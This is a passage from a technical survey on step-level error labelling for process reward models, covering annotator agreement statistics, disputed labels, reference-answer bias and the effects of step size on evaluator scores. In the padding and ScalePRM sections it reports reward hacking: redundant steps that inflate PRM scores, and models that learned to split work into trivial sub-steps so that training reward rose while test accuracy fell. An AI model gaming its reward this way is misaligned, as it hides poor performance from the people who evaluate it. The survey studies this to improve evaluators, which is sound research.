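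A "wait" also doesn't guarantee a correction. Yang and colleagues show a model's solution to a problem in which chord AB of a circle cuts off a 120° arc and point C lies on that arc. The model states that angle ACB is 60°, objects "Wait, no", and then argues its way back to 60°. The angle is actually 120°, because C lies on the shorter arc. The task is to find the area of triangle ABC, which is the same for either angle, so an answer check might not reveal the mistake. An annotator therefore has to check the model's reconsideration as closely as its original claim.

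### Results of labelling past the first error

Yang and colleagues put their two rules into a prompt and had OpenAI's o1 label the steps. People with university degrees then reviewed a set of labels, along with the model's reasons for them. They accepted 96.3% of o1's judgments, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. Seeing the reasons may have made the reviewers more willing to agree.

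The researchers trained a PRM with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 million labelled samples. When it chose among 64 solutions per problem, it picked a right answer for 81.6% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the best of the five other PRMs. On AIME 2024 it tied for first place at 26.7%. It also did best at judging single steps. Of the steps it accepted, 85% were correct, compared with 64% for a PRM trained on PRM800K. But the PRM800K model accepted nearly every correct step, while the new one rejected about a fifth of them. The single-step test favoured the new PRM because the answer key followed the same two rules and came partly from o1.

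These comparisons mix several differences in the training data. A more direct test used the same solutions and labels, but discarded the labels after each first error. A third PRM also had its labels cut off at the first error, but trained on extra solutions to make up the number. Each PRM then chose among 64 solutions:

| Training labels | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first error | 78.0% | 20.0% |
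| Up to the first error, with extra solutions | 79.2% | 16.7% |
| All steps | 79.2% | 23.3% |

Labelling every step improved results on MATH by 1.2 percentage points when the solutions were the same, but made no difference when the number of labels was the same. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gaps there amount to one or two problems. Labels after the first error seem to be useful mainly because they provide more training data per solution. There is little sign that a PRM learns anything from them that it couldn't learn from more first errors.

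How a PRM's step scores are combined also matters for corrected solutions. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, penalises a solution for a mistake even if the next line fixes it. Yang and colleagues used only the final step's score, so a solution can still score well after a corrected mistake. This makes sense only if the final score reflects whether earlier mistakes still matter. If the PRM scored only the reasoning within the last step, a solution could score well despite an uncorrected earlier error.

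### Exploration and abandoned attempts

A model may also try an approach, find that it doesn't work and drop it. Yeadon and colleagues told annotators that this is not an error in itself. If a solution applies conservation of energy correctly and then discards the idea, every step can be marked correct. But the annotator should mark a step that applies it incorrectly as an error, even if the rest of the solution never uses that step. The annotator should also mark a faulty calculation that leads the model to reject an approach.

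The rule treats exploration like any other text, so annotators don't have to decide which statements are serious. It is still difficult to apply because a model's wording doesn't always show whether a statement is a proposal, such as "perhaps energy is conserved here", or a claim that may be false, such as "energy is conserved here". The treatment of exploratory steps caused more disagreement than anything else in the pilot for the physics project.

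The rule also means that a false step may be weak evidence of a flaw in the final argument, as in the eight physics solutions that reached the correct answer but had a false step in an abandoned or corrected part. One involved the Choi rank, a number that describes a quantum channel. The solution first gave a certain channel's rank as one. Several steps later it calculated the rank correctly, got a different value and went on to the correct result.

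Of the 24 solutions that reached a correct answer despite a false step, only one besides the violin problem had a substantive failure in its supporting argument. The question was how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model argued that all the values above zero come in identical pairs. This is false, since the two that matter are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

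### The first false step and the responsible step

People often want to know which step caused a wrong answer, and that step may come after the first false one. In the physics example of a height written as 2R, the label goes on step 2, but a separate mistake in step 7 determines the answer, so correcting only step 2 would still give the wrong answer.

One can look for the responsible step by correcting each mistake on its own and checking whether the final answer becomes right, but this may not identify a single step. In the invented problem, the model found x = 2 instead of 3 and later added 4 and 4 to get 9. Correcting only x would give 14 if the model still added one too many, and correcting only the addition would give 8. The right answer is 13, so both steps are responsible.

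Mistakes can also cancel out, as in the bakery problem, where correcting either mistake alone would have made the answer wrong. Yeadon and colleagues describe a similar case in theoretical physics, where a wrong factor appeared in two parts of a calculation. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so it squared to 1 and disappeared from the result.

For these reasons, the first false step is the better target for a label that several people have to agree on. However, the label doesn't record how serious the mistake was, so a slip in a side remark gets the same label as a false central lemma.

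### Choosing a rule for the purpose

Stopping the labelling at the first error is sensible when training a PRM on short solutions that seldom correct themselves. Human annotators can use the time saved to label more solutions, and the comparison by Yang and colleagues suggests that this works about as well as labelling every step. For models that often correct themselves, the training data should include corrections and the steps after them. Otherwise, the PRM has to score a kind of text absent from its training data. Labelling these steps requires a person or model to read long solutions to the end and decide whether each correction worked.

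Labelling only the first error gives each solution in a benchmark one answer that is fairly easy to check. However, such a benchmark can't test whether an evaluator recognises a correction, and it doesn't distinguish a solution that recovers after two lines from one that never recovers. A second label could record whether the conclusion still depends on the mistake. Yeadon and colleagues did something similar when they sorted their 24 solutions with correct answers by the role of the error. Hard2Verify's rule is better for grading proofs, where a result is invalid if its support is false, but its step labels shouldn't count as independent tests.

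Diagnosing a model's mistakes in order to improve it requires the most detailed labels. Labels can show whether five bad steps came from five mistakes or from one only if they separate new errors from carried-forward ones. Labeling steps this way requires a reliable record of which steps depend on which, and so far researchers have mostly relied on language models to produce it. Even with such a record, finding the step responsible for a wrong answer requires reworking the solution with each mistake corrected.

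## How often annotators agree

Two annotators who follow the same rules can still mark different steps. To measure how often they agree, researchers have several people label the same solutions independently and compare the labels. Reported agreement ranges from 43% to almost 100%. The figures differ partly because some annotators had harder decisions to make, but also because the projects used different measures of agreement and excluded different labels before calculating it.

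### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of solutions that two annotators label the same way. With more than two annotators, researchers can average it over all pairs, which gives pairwise agreement.

Percent agreement can be high by luck. Suppose two annotators each reject 5 of 100 solutions at random. On average they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the solutions without reading any of them. Kappa corrects for this:

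kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It also works when some solutions have more annotators than others.

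Exact-step agreement is how often two annotators name the same step as the first error. Chance matches are rarer here because there are more possible answers. Two annotators who each picked a step at random from a ten-step solution would agree 10% of the time.

Uesato and colleagues report two agreement rates that differ much more after correction for chance. On their training data, annotators had to name the first major mistake, if there was one. They agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. On their evaluation data, annotators had to decide whether a solution with a correct final answer was entirely free of mistakes. They agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. These last two figures imply that chance agreement was about 80%, which was high because both annotators accepted most of the solutions.

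The annotated solutions also differed. Uesato and colleagues observe that errors can be more subtle in solutions with correct answers than in those with wrong answers, which often have one clear mistake.

This disagreement makes the published error rates uncertain. For the system with a PRM trained on human step labels, the 3.5% error rate given earlier is an average over annotators. The rate is 0.5% if both annotators must find an error and 6.5% if one is enough. Of 200 solutions, both annotators rejected one, and only one annotator rejected each of another twelve. They agreed on 94% of the solutions, but they would agree on about 93% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.11. For the system whose reward model learned from final answers, the error rate ranges from 0.6% to 8.3%, which covers almost all of the first system's range.

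In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) asked annotators nearly the same question about 2,000 model-written answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.87 for problems adapted from GSM8K and 0.76 for harder ones adapted from MATH. The 0.87 is far above the 0.34 for GSM8K solutions, but this set included answers with a wrong final result, which an annotator can reject without finding a subtle flaw. Liang and colleagues also excluded annotators with accuracy below 90% and answers with several independent errors that they could not put in order. None of these kappas measures agreement about individual steps.

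### The first error in physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues measured agreement on three questions about the same solutions, so their figures show most clearly how much harder it is to locate an error than to notice one. In a pilot, the lead author labelled nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video, and six annotators then independently labelled another 18. In the main study, they compared the physicists' labels with those from two debating models.

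| Question | Pairs of people, pilot | People and models, main study |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% | 51.4% |

In both columns, agreement is high on the final answer, somewhat lower on whether there is an error, and much lower on where it is. The two columns cover different solutions, and the 51.4% counts only cases where both sides named a step. The main study doesn't give a useful figure for agreement between people, because its 204 human annotations covered 198 different solutions, leaving only six repeats.

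If both sides had picked steps at random, they would have agreed 15.1% of the time. The corrected figure is

(0.514 − 0.151) / (1 − 0.151) ≈ 0.43

This is a kind of kappa, but its chance level assumes that annotators are equally likely to choose any step. They may favour some positions, for example because first errors tend to come early. If that raised the chance level to 25%, the corrected figure would fall to 0.35.

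In the pilot, agreement rose from 43.4% to 64.3% when the researchers allowed a difference of one step. Some increase was inevitable, because two random choices in a ten-step solution match exactly 10% of the time and fall within one step of each other 28% of the time. Corrected for chance at these rates, agreement still rises from 0.37 to 0.50. So a good part of the disagreement was between neighbouring steps, although 18 solutions are too few for a precise estimate.

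### Unanimous experts in ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues first gave each ProcessBench solution to three experts. If their labels differed, a fourth and then a fifth expert labelled the solution. The researchers kept it once three experts agreed and discarded it if no three of the five labels matched. The table gives the share of kept solutions on which the first three experts agreed.

| Collection | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
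|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement falls as the problems get harder. It is also much lower for solutions with an error, partly because the experts had to choose the same step to count as agreeing. For solutions without an error, it was enough that no expert marked one.

These rates leave out the solutions that caused the most disagreement. Across all four collections, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions that were kept. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because no three labels matched, so the first three experts can't have agreed on any of those. They therefore agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions they labelled (0.66 × 0.70).

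Three people all agree less often than two do, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the pairwise figures from physics. But we can estimate pairwise agreement among the first three experts from how many experts each label needed. If the first three agreed, all three pairs matched. If a fourth expert settled the label, exactly one pair matched, and if a fifth did, at most one pair matched. For the kept Omni-MATH solutions with an error, this gives pairwise agreement of between 56% and 65%.

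Discarded solutions also had at most one matching pair among the first three experts. If 30% of the Omni-MATH solutions in question were discarded, the range becomes 39% to 56%. The real discard rate for such hard solutions was probably higher, which would lower the range. Doctoral-level mathematicians therefore seem to agree on Olympiad problems about as often as the physicists did, even though the two projects' published figures look quite different.

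The same method gives 85% to 87% agreement for all kept GSM8K solutions, while Uesato and colleagues report 92% agreement on the first mistake in GSM8K solutions. Both figures are inflated because one project excluded disputed solutions and the other excluded annotators who often disagreed with the rest. The GSM8K annotators also had to mark only major mistakes, which may be easier to agree on.

### Discussion and simpler tasks

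*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected first-error labels for 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Three annotators labelled each solution and explained any error they found. If they disagreed, they read one another's labels and explanations, and could change their minds or argue back. In a second round, they read the replies and decided again. The researchers kept a solution if at least two of the three then agreed.

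All three annotators agreed on between 72.0% and 92.1% of the kept solutions, depending on the subject. The reported overall rate is 76.4%, but the rates for the nine subjects average about 81%. These rates appear to include changes made during the discussion. If so, they measure how often the annotators reached a consensus, and initial agreement must have been lower. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of solutions, half the rate for ProcessBench. This is weak evidence that discussion resolves disputes, because their requirement of two matching labels out of three is also easier to meet than ProcessBench's three out of five.

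Annotators can agree almost perfectly on the first error when the material is simple enough. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had at least three people without special expertise label solutions to four kinds of task: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction and multistep arithmetic. In one sorting problem, the first mistake is a step that leaves "hypochlorite" out of the list. Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was between 0.979 and 0.998.

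Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous. The solutions weren't especially short, averaging 5 to 12 steps, and annotators stopped at the first error, as in PRM800K. The first-error format alone therefore can't explain low agreement on Olympiad and physics problems. In the simple tasks, each step must follow from the last by a fixed procedure, so an annotator can check it without judging how much explanation it needs.

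### Models as annotators

Models have come much closer to human annotators since 2023. On the simple tasks where people agreed almost perfectly, Tyen and colleagues found that GPT-4, judging one step at a time, gave the right answer for 43% to 68% of solutions, depending on the task. By 2025, the results depended heavily on the model. In the work on labelling past the first error, reviewers accepted nearly all of o1's judgments but only about two-thirds of GPT-4o's.

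The 2026 physics study compared the models' labels with labels that physicists produced independently, which is a harder test than asking a reviewer to approve the models' labels. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each solution, GPT-5.5 argued against those labels, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled each solution separately, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing both sets of labels and the arguments.

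The models and physicists named the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for pairs of people in the pilot. On this evidence, strong models now agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another, although the two figures come from different solutions. GPT-5.5 may also have missed mistakes in the third of the solutions that it wrote.

Agreement with people is also a limited measure of a model's quality. If two physicists agree only half the time, a model that always found the true first error would still often disagree with at least one of them. In the finished physics dataset, the physicists and the models all chose the step in the final label for only 19 of the 107 solutions with an error, though some of the others had no human label. A researcher who wants to replace people with a model should therefore check its disputed labels closely instead of relying on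 the agreement rate.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement occurs because one annotator missed an error. Uesato and colleagues looked at the work of four annotators who often disagreed with others and found that these four had usually made mistakes. Better screening or more careful reading can fix this kind of disagreement.

But missed errors can't easily explain the disagreement about solutions with correct answers. Of the thirteen solutions that at least one annotator rejected in the example above, both rejected only one. Suppose all thirteen contained real errors and each annotator caught an error with probability d. The share caught by both, out of those caught by either, would be

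d² / (1 − (1 − d)²) = d / (2 − d)

For this to equal 1/13, d must be 1/7, so each annotator would have missed six errors out of seven. That is unlikely for people who passed a test in finding mistakes. More likely, some of the thirteen rejections were false alarms or depended on what the annotator considered a major mistake.

Unclear rules cause a second kind of disagreement, in which annotators see the same text but interpret their task differently. The treatment of abandoned attempts in the physics pilot was one example. In a more trivial case from the GSM8K data, a solution correctly adds up the animals that two people caught at the beach but has an empty step before the final answer. An annotator, who had no rule for empty steps, marked this one as the first error, while Uesato and colleagues considered the solution correct.

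A clear rule can help annotators agree even when categories seem to overlap. Liang and colleagues told annotators that a wrong equation was a logical error and that a correct equation with a wrong result was a computational error. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the types of answer error.

Annotators may also agree about what went wrong but place it in different steps. Yeadon and colleagues report that neighbouring steps were often both defensible as the first error. In the solution with t(t − 21) described earlier, one annotator could choose the remark that the expression "looks simpler", because it isn't simpler, and another could choose the false factorization in the next line. A rule about misleading remarks would settle this, but more mathematical skill wouldn't. The choice between the two steps may not matter for purposes such as finding a passage to rewrite.

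Finally, annotators may not know whether a step is true. This probably explains much of the fall in agreement from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, although harder problems also have longer solutions with more places to mark. Sun and colleagues let annotators skip a solution if they didn't know enough about the subject, which prevents some guesses.

Sometimes the problem itself is uncertain. Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 of their 90 main questions during labelling, including one about how long a material lasts under repeated stress. The reference answer was based on a maximum of 10⁷ cycles, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. An annotator who knew only one of these conventions would have marked the other assumption as false.

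### Screening and checking annotators

Researchers usually test annotators before hiring them. Uesato and colleagues tested candidates on solutions where three of the paper's authors agreed about the first major mistake, and candidates had to get at least three out of four right. Clear-cut cases like these can show whether someone can follow the mathematics, but they reveal little about how that person would handle borderline steps. If there were only four solutions, a candidate who was right half the time would have a 31% chance of passing.

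For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues required annotators to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. The researchers had marked which steps it would be reasonable to reject, so a question could have more than one acceptable answer. The 75% is a minimum for agreement with the researchers, so it can't be compared with the rates at which annotators agree with one another. With only 30 questions, an annotator whose true agreement rate was 70% would still pass about 28% of the time.

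Some weak annotators pass a short test, so both projects kept checking annotators' work. Uesato and colleagues had two people label 20% of the training problems and removed annotators who agreed with the other labeller less than 75% of the time. This excluded four of the 21 annotators and 21% of the labelled data. The 92% agreement rate was calculated on the same double-labelled problems after the removals, so it is slightly too high. The researchers expected this bias to be small because most annotators had either clearly high or clearly low agreement.

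Lightman and colleagues mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each of the ten rounds of the main phase. They used the results to remove annotators whose work had worsened and to write training material about common mistakes. In all, annotators produced 1,085,590 step labels. About 800,000 remained after the researchers excluded the test labels and those for steps that annotators couldn't complete.

Hard2Verify relied more on review. Pandit and colleagues had one annotator grade each solution, put the grades through three rounds of human review, and checked samples themselves. The project took more than 500 hours for 200 solutions, or at least two and a half hours each. The initial grading took about 90 minutes, which leaves roughly an hour per solution for everything else, or about 20 minutes for each review. That is enough time to check the annotator's argument that a step is wrong, but perhaps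 not to work through a nine-step Olympiad proof again. Reviewers are therefore more likely to catch a correct step marked as wrong than an error the first annotator missed.

Sun and colleagues paid annotators two dollars per solution. In a pilot, each solution took the annotators about 10 minutes.

### What researchers do with disputed labels

One way to settle disagreements is by majority vote, as Tyen and colleagues did. This works well when disagreements come from rare slips, since two annotators are unlikely to make the same one. It works less well when most annotators miss a subtle error, because they outvote the annotator who found it.

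Another way to handle disagreement is adjudication, in which one person decides between the conflicting labels. This keeps hard solutions in the dataset, but their labels then depend on that person's judgment. In the physics study, the lead author set the label for 42 of the 237 solutions without seeing whether each proposed label came from a person or a model. Hiding the source prevents favouritism but doesn't correct the lead author's mistakes.

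The adjudicated labels were also concentrated in the group with the least evidence, solutions with a correct answer and a false step. Of these 24 solutions, 16 had a label set by adjudication, so the share of correct-answer solutions with a false step is less certain than the counts alone suggest. A dataset with adjudicated labels should also include the original labels, so that other researchers can check whether a result depends on the disputed cases.

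Discarding disputed solutions leaves only labels that several people support, which suits a benchmark that accepts only one answer per solution. But the benchmark then contains fewer of the ambiguous or difficult solutions that an evaluator would encounter in practice. ProcessBench probably also contains too few solutions with errors, because experts needed more attempts to agree on these.

Discarding the work of particular annotators, as in the GSM8K project, risks losing valid labels. An annotator may disagree with everyone else because of carelessness or because of a stricter but equally valid reading of the rules. Uesato and colleagues reduced this risk by inspecting disagreements before attributing them to mistakes.

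Researchers can also revise the annotation rules. Pandit and colleagues labelled three solutions themselves, reviewed pilot work with the annotators, and revised the instructions in response to their comments. Yeadon and colleagues used their pilot to decide how to treat abandoned attempts. Both groups did this before the main labelling began. Changing a rule halfway through changes what the label means, so researchers must then relabel the earlier solutions or accept that the same step could be labelled correct in one part of the dataset and wrong in another.

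Revising a rule can raise agreement without making annotators better at finding errors. For example, if two steps could each defensibly be marked as the error, a rule to choose the earlier one would turn many near misses into exact matches. This is useful for a benchmark, but evaluators need to know that the labels would then partly reflect a convention.

### Help and bias from reference solutions

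A reference solution mainly helps annotators who are uncertain about the mathematics. In ProcessBench, it addressed the hesitation that had made the experts slower and less accurate. Zheng and colleagues still told the experts to check each step of the model's solution, because a valid solution may look nothing like the reference.

The GSM8K project provides some evidence that a reference solution can bias annotators. Uesato and colleagues at first asked annotators to write a corrected version of each mistaken step. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution, even when the model had been using a different, valid approach. The researchers dropped the task, partly for this reason and partly because they couldn't easily measure agreement on corrections. Annotators who rely on the reference in this way might also reject a sound step because it doesn't appear there.

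Lightman and colleagues thought that the final answer alone could help annotators notice their own misunderstandings. But a correct answer may make a reader less suspicious of the steps that lead to it. Yeadon and colleagues had the reference answers when they made their labels, and they acknowledge that this could have led them to miss subtle errors.

An experiment in the same study measured this effect in models. The researchers gave seven evaluators solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. In 177 cases, the evaluator had earlier found the exact first error without a reference answer. When told the answer was correct, it accepted the solution in 98 of those cases (55%). The experiment did not test people, who may be less easily misled.

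Reference answers can be wrong in ordinary use too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. For hard problems, it may be best for annotators to record a label both before and after they see the reference. Researchers could then check whether each change corrected a misunderstanding or only made the label agree with the reference. This would take longer, but a small sample would be enough to estimate the size of the bias.

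## How step size changes evaluator accuracy

Merging steps can change an evaluator's score even if its judgments stay the same, because the test becomes easier or harder. Larger steps may also change the judgments, for example by keeping an equation together with the sentence that introduces it. Published comparisons often mix the two effects, so it helps to first calculate how much merging alone would change the score.

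### Effects of arithmetic alone

Suppose a solution has twelve steps, one of which is wrong. A random guess finds the wrong step 8.3% of the time. If someone merges the steps into four blocks of three, a random guess finds the block containing the wrong step 25% of the time.

Merging steps also raises the share of units that contain an error. If each small step has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a block of three has a 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% chance of containing an error.

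The last three rows of the table describe a hypothetical evaluator that accepts 96% of sound steps and catches 70% of wrong ones. It rejects a larger unit if it rejects any step in that unit, and each faulty unit has one wrong step.

| | 12 steps | 4 blocks of three | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of guessing where the error is | 8.3% | 25% | 100% |
| Units with an error | 5% | 14.3% | 46.0% |
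| Accuracy from accepting every unit | 95% | 85.7% | 54.0% |
| Sound units accepted | 96% | 88.5% | 61.3% |
| Faulty units caught | 70% | 72.4% | 80.9% |
| Balanced F1 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 69.7 |

The evaluator's judgments of the small steps are the same in every column, but its balanced F1 falls by 11 points as the units get larger. A larger unit contains more steps that the evaluator could wrongly reject. The evaluator also catches more faulty units, but partly by luck, because wrongly rejecting a sound step still leads it to reject a unit that has an error elsewhere.

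Plain accuracy can change far more with step size. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. An evaluator that marked everything correct would therefore be 73.1% accurate on steps and 14.2% accurate on solutions.

The 14.3% figure for blocks assumes that errors are independent. If every step in an affected block were wrong, only 5% of blocks would contain an error, and if no two wrong steps shared a block, 15% would. Carried-forward errors tend to cluster, so the real figure may be well below 14.3%.

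### Combining step scores

Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, favours solutions with fewer steps. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.82 for ten steps and 0.55 for thirty. A sound thirty-step solution then scores about the same as a ten-step solution with one doubtful step scored 0.65.

Multiplication doesn't have to cause this bias. The probability that three steps are all correct is

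P(all correct) = P(1st correct) × P(2nd correct, given the 1st) × P(3rd correct, given the first two)

The product of the small steps' probabilities is also the probability that the merged step is correct. If three small steps should each score 0.98, the merged step should score 0.98³ = 0.94, and ten merged steps give the same product, 0.55, as thirty small ones. Multiplying scores favors solutions with fewer steps when a PRM gives short and long steps similar scores, even though a long step has more places to go wrong.

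Two other ways to combine the scores are averaging them and taking the lowest. The next table shows the results of all three methods for the same text split into ten or thirty steps. Each sound step scores 0.98, and the faulty version has one step that scores 0.05.

| | Sound, 10 steps | Sound, 30 steps | Faulty, 10 steps | Faulty, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
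| Lowest | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The average has the opposite weakness to the product, because finer steps dilute the bad score and raise the faulty solution's average. The lowest score stays the same here, but real scores are noisy, so more steps make an unusually low score more likely.

### Padding a solution with extra steps

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested how PRMs respond to extra steps that add nothing. They had a Llama model write solutions to 1,000 problems and put errors into half of them. They then inserted redundant restatements and checks that left the final answer unchanged. If a PRM averages its step scores, adding m steps to a solution with k steps changes its score by

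m / (k + m) × (average score of added steps − average score of original steps)

For example, adding five restatements that score 0.9 to ten steps that average 0.7 raises the solution's score to 0.77.

The researchers used 4,687 solutions to measure how strongly each evaluator's score correlated with whether the final answer was correct. They also counted how often padding raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

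| Evaluator | Correlation before padding | Change after padding | Scores raised by over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | −0.128 | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | −0.089 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | −0.093 | 38.8% |
| Skywork PRM | 0.412 | −0.048 | 11.8% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | +0.059 | 1.9% |
| Llama-3-8B as a critic | 0.340 | −0.010 | Not reported |

Padding lowered the correlation for four of the five PRMs, and the fifth's was already low. The critic model hardly changed. Length alone doesn't explain the results, because neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012. The PRM seems to respond to the restatements themselves, so the evaluator's behaviour really changes and the effect isn't just arithmetic. However, the experiment added text, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same text were divided into more steps.

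A model rewarded for its share of correct steps can learn to raise that share by adding easy steps. One reward design in *ScalePRM* (2025) gave 40% of the weight to the share of correct steps and the rest to the verdict on the whole solution. Models trained with it learned to break simple operations into far too many sub-steps, each easy to get right. Their training rewards kept rising, but their test accuracy was the lowest among the designs compared.

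### Scoring the same solutions at different points

Liu and colleagues, who divide solutions where the model is uncertain, came closer to testing a change of steps alone. They left each PRM unchanged and varied only whether it scored solutions at low-confidence tokens, line breaks or five random positions. They then used each PRM to choose among 64 solutions per problem, ranking the solutions by their lowest score.

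| PRM | Usual positions | Right answers, usual positions | Right answers, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Llama | Low confidence | 90.45% | 90.22% |
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral | Low confidence | 85.82% | 86.96% |
| Math-Shepherd, Mistral | Line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% |
| ER-PRM, Llama | Line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% |

The changes are small and go in both directions. If the percentages are out of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, as they appear to be, the differences amount to 3 to 15 problems. One likely reason the changes are small is that a PRM reads all the text before the point it scores, so a later score can still reflect an earlier mistake.

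This is good evidence that choosing among finished solutions to easy problems doesn't depend much on exactly where the solutions are divided into steps. It provides little evidence about finding errors, since a PRM can choose a solution with the right answer without locating the errors in the others. Both the number of scores per solution and their positions varied, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer steps from that of having different ones.

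Where a solution is split into steps may matter more when the evaluator must judge each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes PRMs that penalise valid partial steps because the split falls at an awkward point in a sentence.

### Training on merged steps

Step size can also vary in the training data. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, merged neighbouring PRM800K steps into larger ones and trained PRMs first on the merged steps, then on the original ones. The PRMs still scored single steps during testing. The researchers tested three training formulas, two base models and two sets of problems, and used each PRM to choose among 8 to 64 solutions.

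Merging steps in pairs improved the average result in all twelve comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Larger blocks improved results less reliably. With blocks of up to four steps, one of the training formulas did worse on MATH problems than without merging.

The consistency is encouraging, but merging steps in pairs also increased the number of training examples by about half. A fair control would have added the same number of ordinary steps. Without one, the improvement could come from the larger steps or from the extra examples.

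Merged steps also need new labels. Hu and colleagues gave each block the label of its last step. In their seven-step example, steps 4 and 7 are wrong. A block of steps 1–4 is labelled wrong, but a block of steps 4–6 is labelled correct because step 6 is correct. This problem matters less in PRM800K, where most labelling stops at the first error, so a wrong step is usually the last in its block. If labelling continued past the first error, many blocks containing mistakes would be labelled correct.

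*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that merges only two steps at a time, because it is hard to write a rule that gives a sensible label to every mixture of steps in a larger block. A block of four, for example, might contain one positive, one neutral and two negative steps.

### Coarse and fine labels for function calls

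The clearest comparison of coarse and fine labels comes from outside mathematics. *ToolPRM* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied function calls, the structured requests a language model sends to other software. A call names a function and gives a value for each of its arguments. A program can label every part by comparing it with the accepted answers, which avoids disputes between annotators.

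Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris in Celsius, and the model requests the right function and city but the wrong temperature unit. Lin and colleagues trained three evaluators, which would learn from different labels for this call:

| Part of the response | Whole response only | Coarse labels | Fine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | – | Correct | Correct |
| City | – | – | Correct |
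| Temperature unit | – | – | Wrong |
| All arguments | – | Wrong | Wrong |
| The call | – | Wrong | Wrong |
| The whole response | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

One mistake makes 100% of the labels wrong in the first scheme, 75% in the second and 67% in the third. Evaluators are therefore hard to compare by their accuracy on their own labels, so Lin and colleagues also measured how often each evaluator judged the whole response correctly.

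| Training labels | Accuracy on its own labels | Accuracy on whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response only | 98.39% | 98.39% |
| Coarse | 98.87% | 99.06% |
| Fine | 99.11% | 99.38% |

All three evaluators are far above the 78.8% accuracy that accepting every response would give. They gave about 1,060, 620 and 410 wrong verdicts on the 66,049 test responses. Finer labels therefore removed about 60% of the mistakes, although accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

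The three evaluators started from the same model and trained on the same responses, so neither can explain the result. But finer labelling also produced more labels, with 5.1 million fine labels in the training set and only 594,434 whole-response labels. The experiment shows that labelling the parts of a response helps, but not whether the benefit comes from the size of the parts or the number of labels. The result also may not apply to proofs, where a person often has to judge whether a small step is justified.

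Errors in the dataset also cluster strongly. In the training set, 14.3% of the fine labels are wrong, and each response has about 8.6 labels on average. If the errors were independent, roughly 73% of responses would contain at least one. Only 21.5% do, because a single wrong argument also makes the labels for the arguments, the call and the whole response wrong.

### Accepting a neighbouring step

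Another way to make the unit coarser is to keep the steps the same and accept a model's choice if it is close to the labelled step. Yeadon and colleagues did this with eight models that looked for the first false step in physics solutions. Without a reference answer, the models found the exact step in 26.1% of the solutions with an error. Accepting a choice within one step of the label raised this figure by 11.1 percentage points.

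The researchers then calculated how often each model would have been right if it had flagged the same solutions but chosen the step at random. Accepting neighbouring steps raised this chance rate by 13.6 points, more than it raised the models' actual accuracy.

That comparison alone is inconclusive, because an evaluator that always found the exact step would gain nothing from a wider target, while the chance rate would still rise. Yeadon and colleagues therefore corrected both results for chance, as kappa does, to get a skill score. Skill was 0.199 for exact matches and 0.201 for matches within one step. When the models also had the correct final answer, the figures were 0.306 and 0.321. On this measure, the wider target made the models look better without revealing much extra ability.

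The skill score counts solutions in which the model missed the error entirely as failures at both tolerances, which makes near misses harder to see. In a rough recalculation that leaves out the 38% of cases in which the model named no step, skill rises from about 0.34 to 0.39, and random placement accounts for about four fifths of the raw gain. A few of the wrong flags seem to have been near misses. Accepting neighbouring steps made a bigger difference to agreement between the physicists in the pilot, even after correction for chance.

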